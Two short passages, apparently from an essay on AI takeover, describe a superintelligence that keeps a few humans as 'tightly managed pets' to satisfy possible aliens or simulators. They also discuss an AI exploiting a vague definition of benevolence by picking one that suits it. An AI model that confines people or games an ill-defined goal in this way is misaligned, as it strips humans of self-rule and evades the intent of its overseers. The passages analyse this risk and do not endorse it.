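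Aliens could see so little of how an AI treated humans that a few thousand healthy people at the border might satisfy them, whatever life was like elsewhere. *Living with AGI how to avoid extinction* discusses a future in which humans survive only as "tightly managed pets or biological insurance". An AI that kept humans to show to aliens would have reason to manage them this way. It could limit their numbers and keep them from technology, and it would have no reason to let them run their own affairs. This could last as long as the AI remained uncertain about aliens, and some people would consider such a life worse than extinction.

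Simulators could see how people lived, so they could insist that people do more than merely exist. A distant AI that cared about people and took part in evidential cooperation could insist on this too, since it would want them to flourish. But the superintelligence would have to guess what either meant by a good life. Turchin thinks it is safer not to define benevolence exactly. This may stop an AI from exploiting a badly worded definition, but it also leaves the AI free to choose a definition that suits it.
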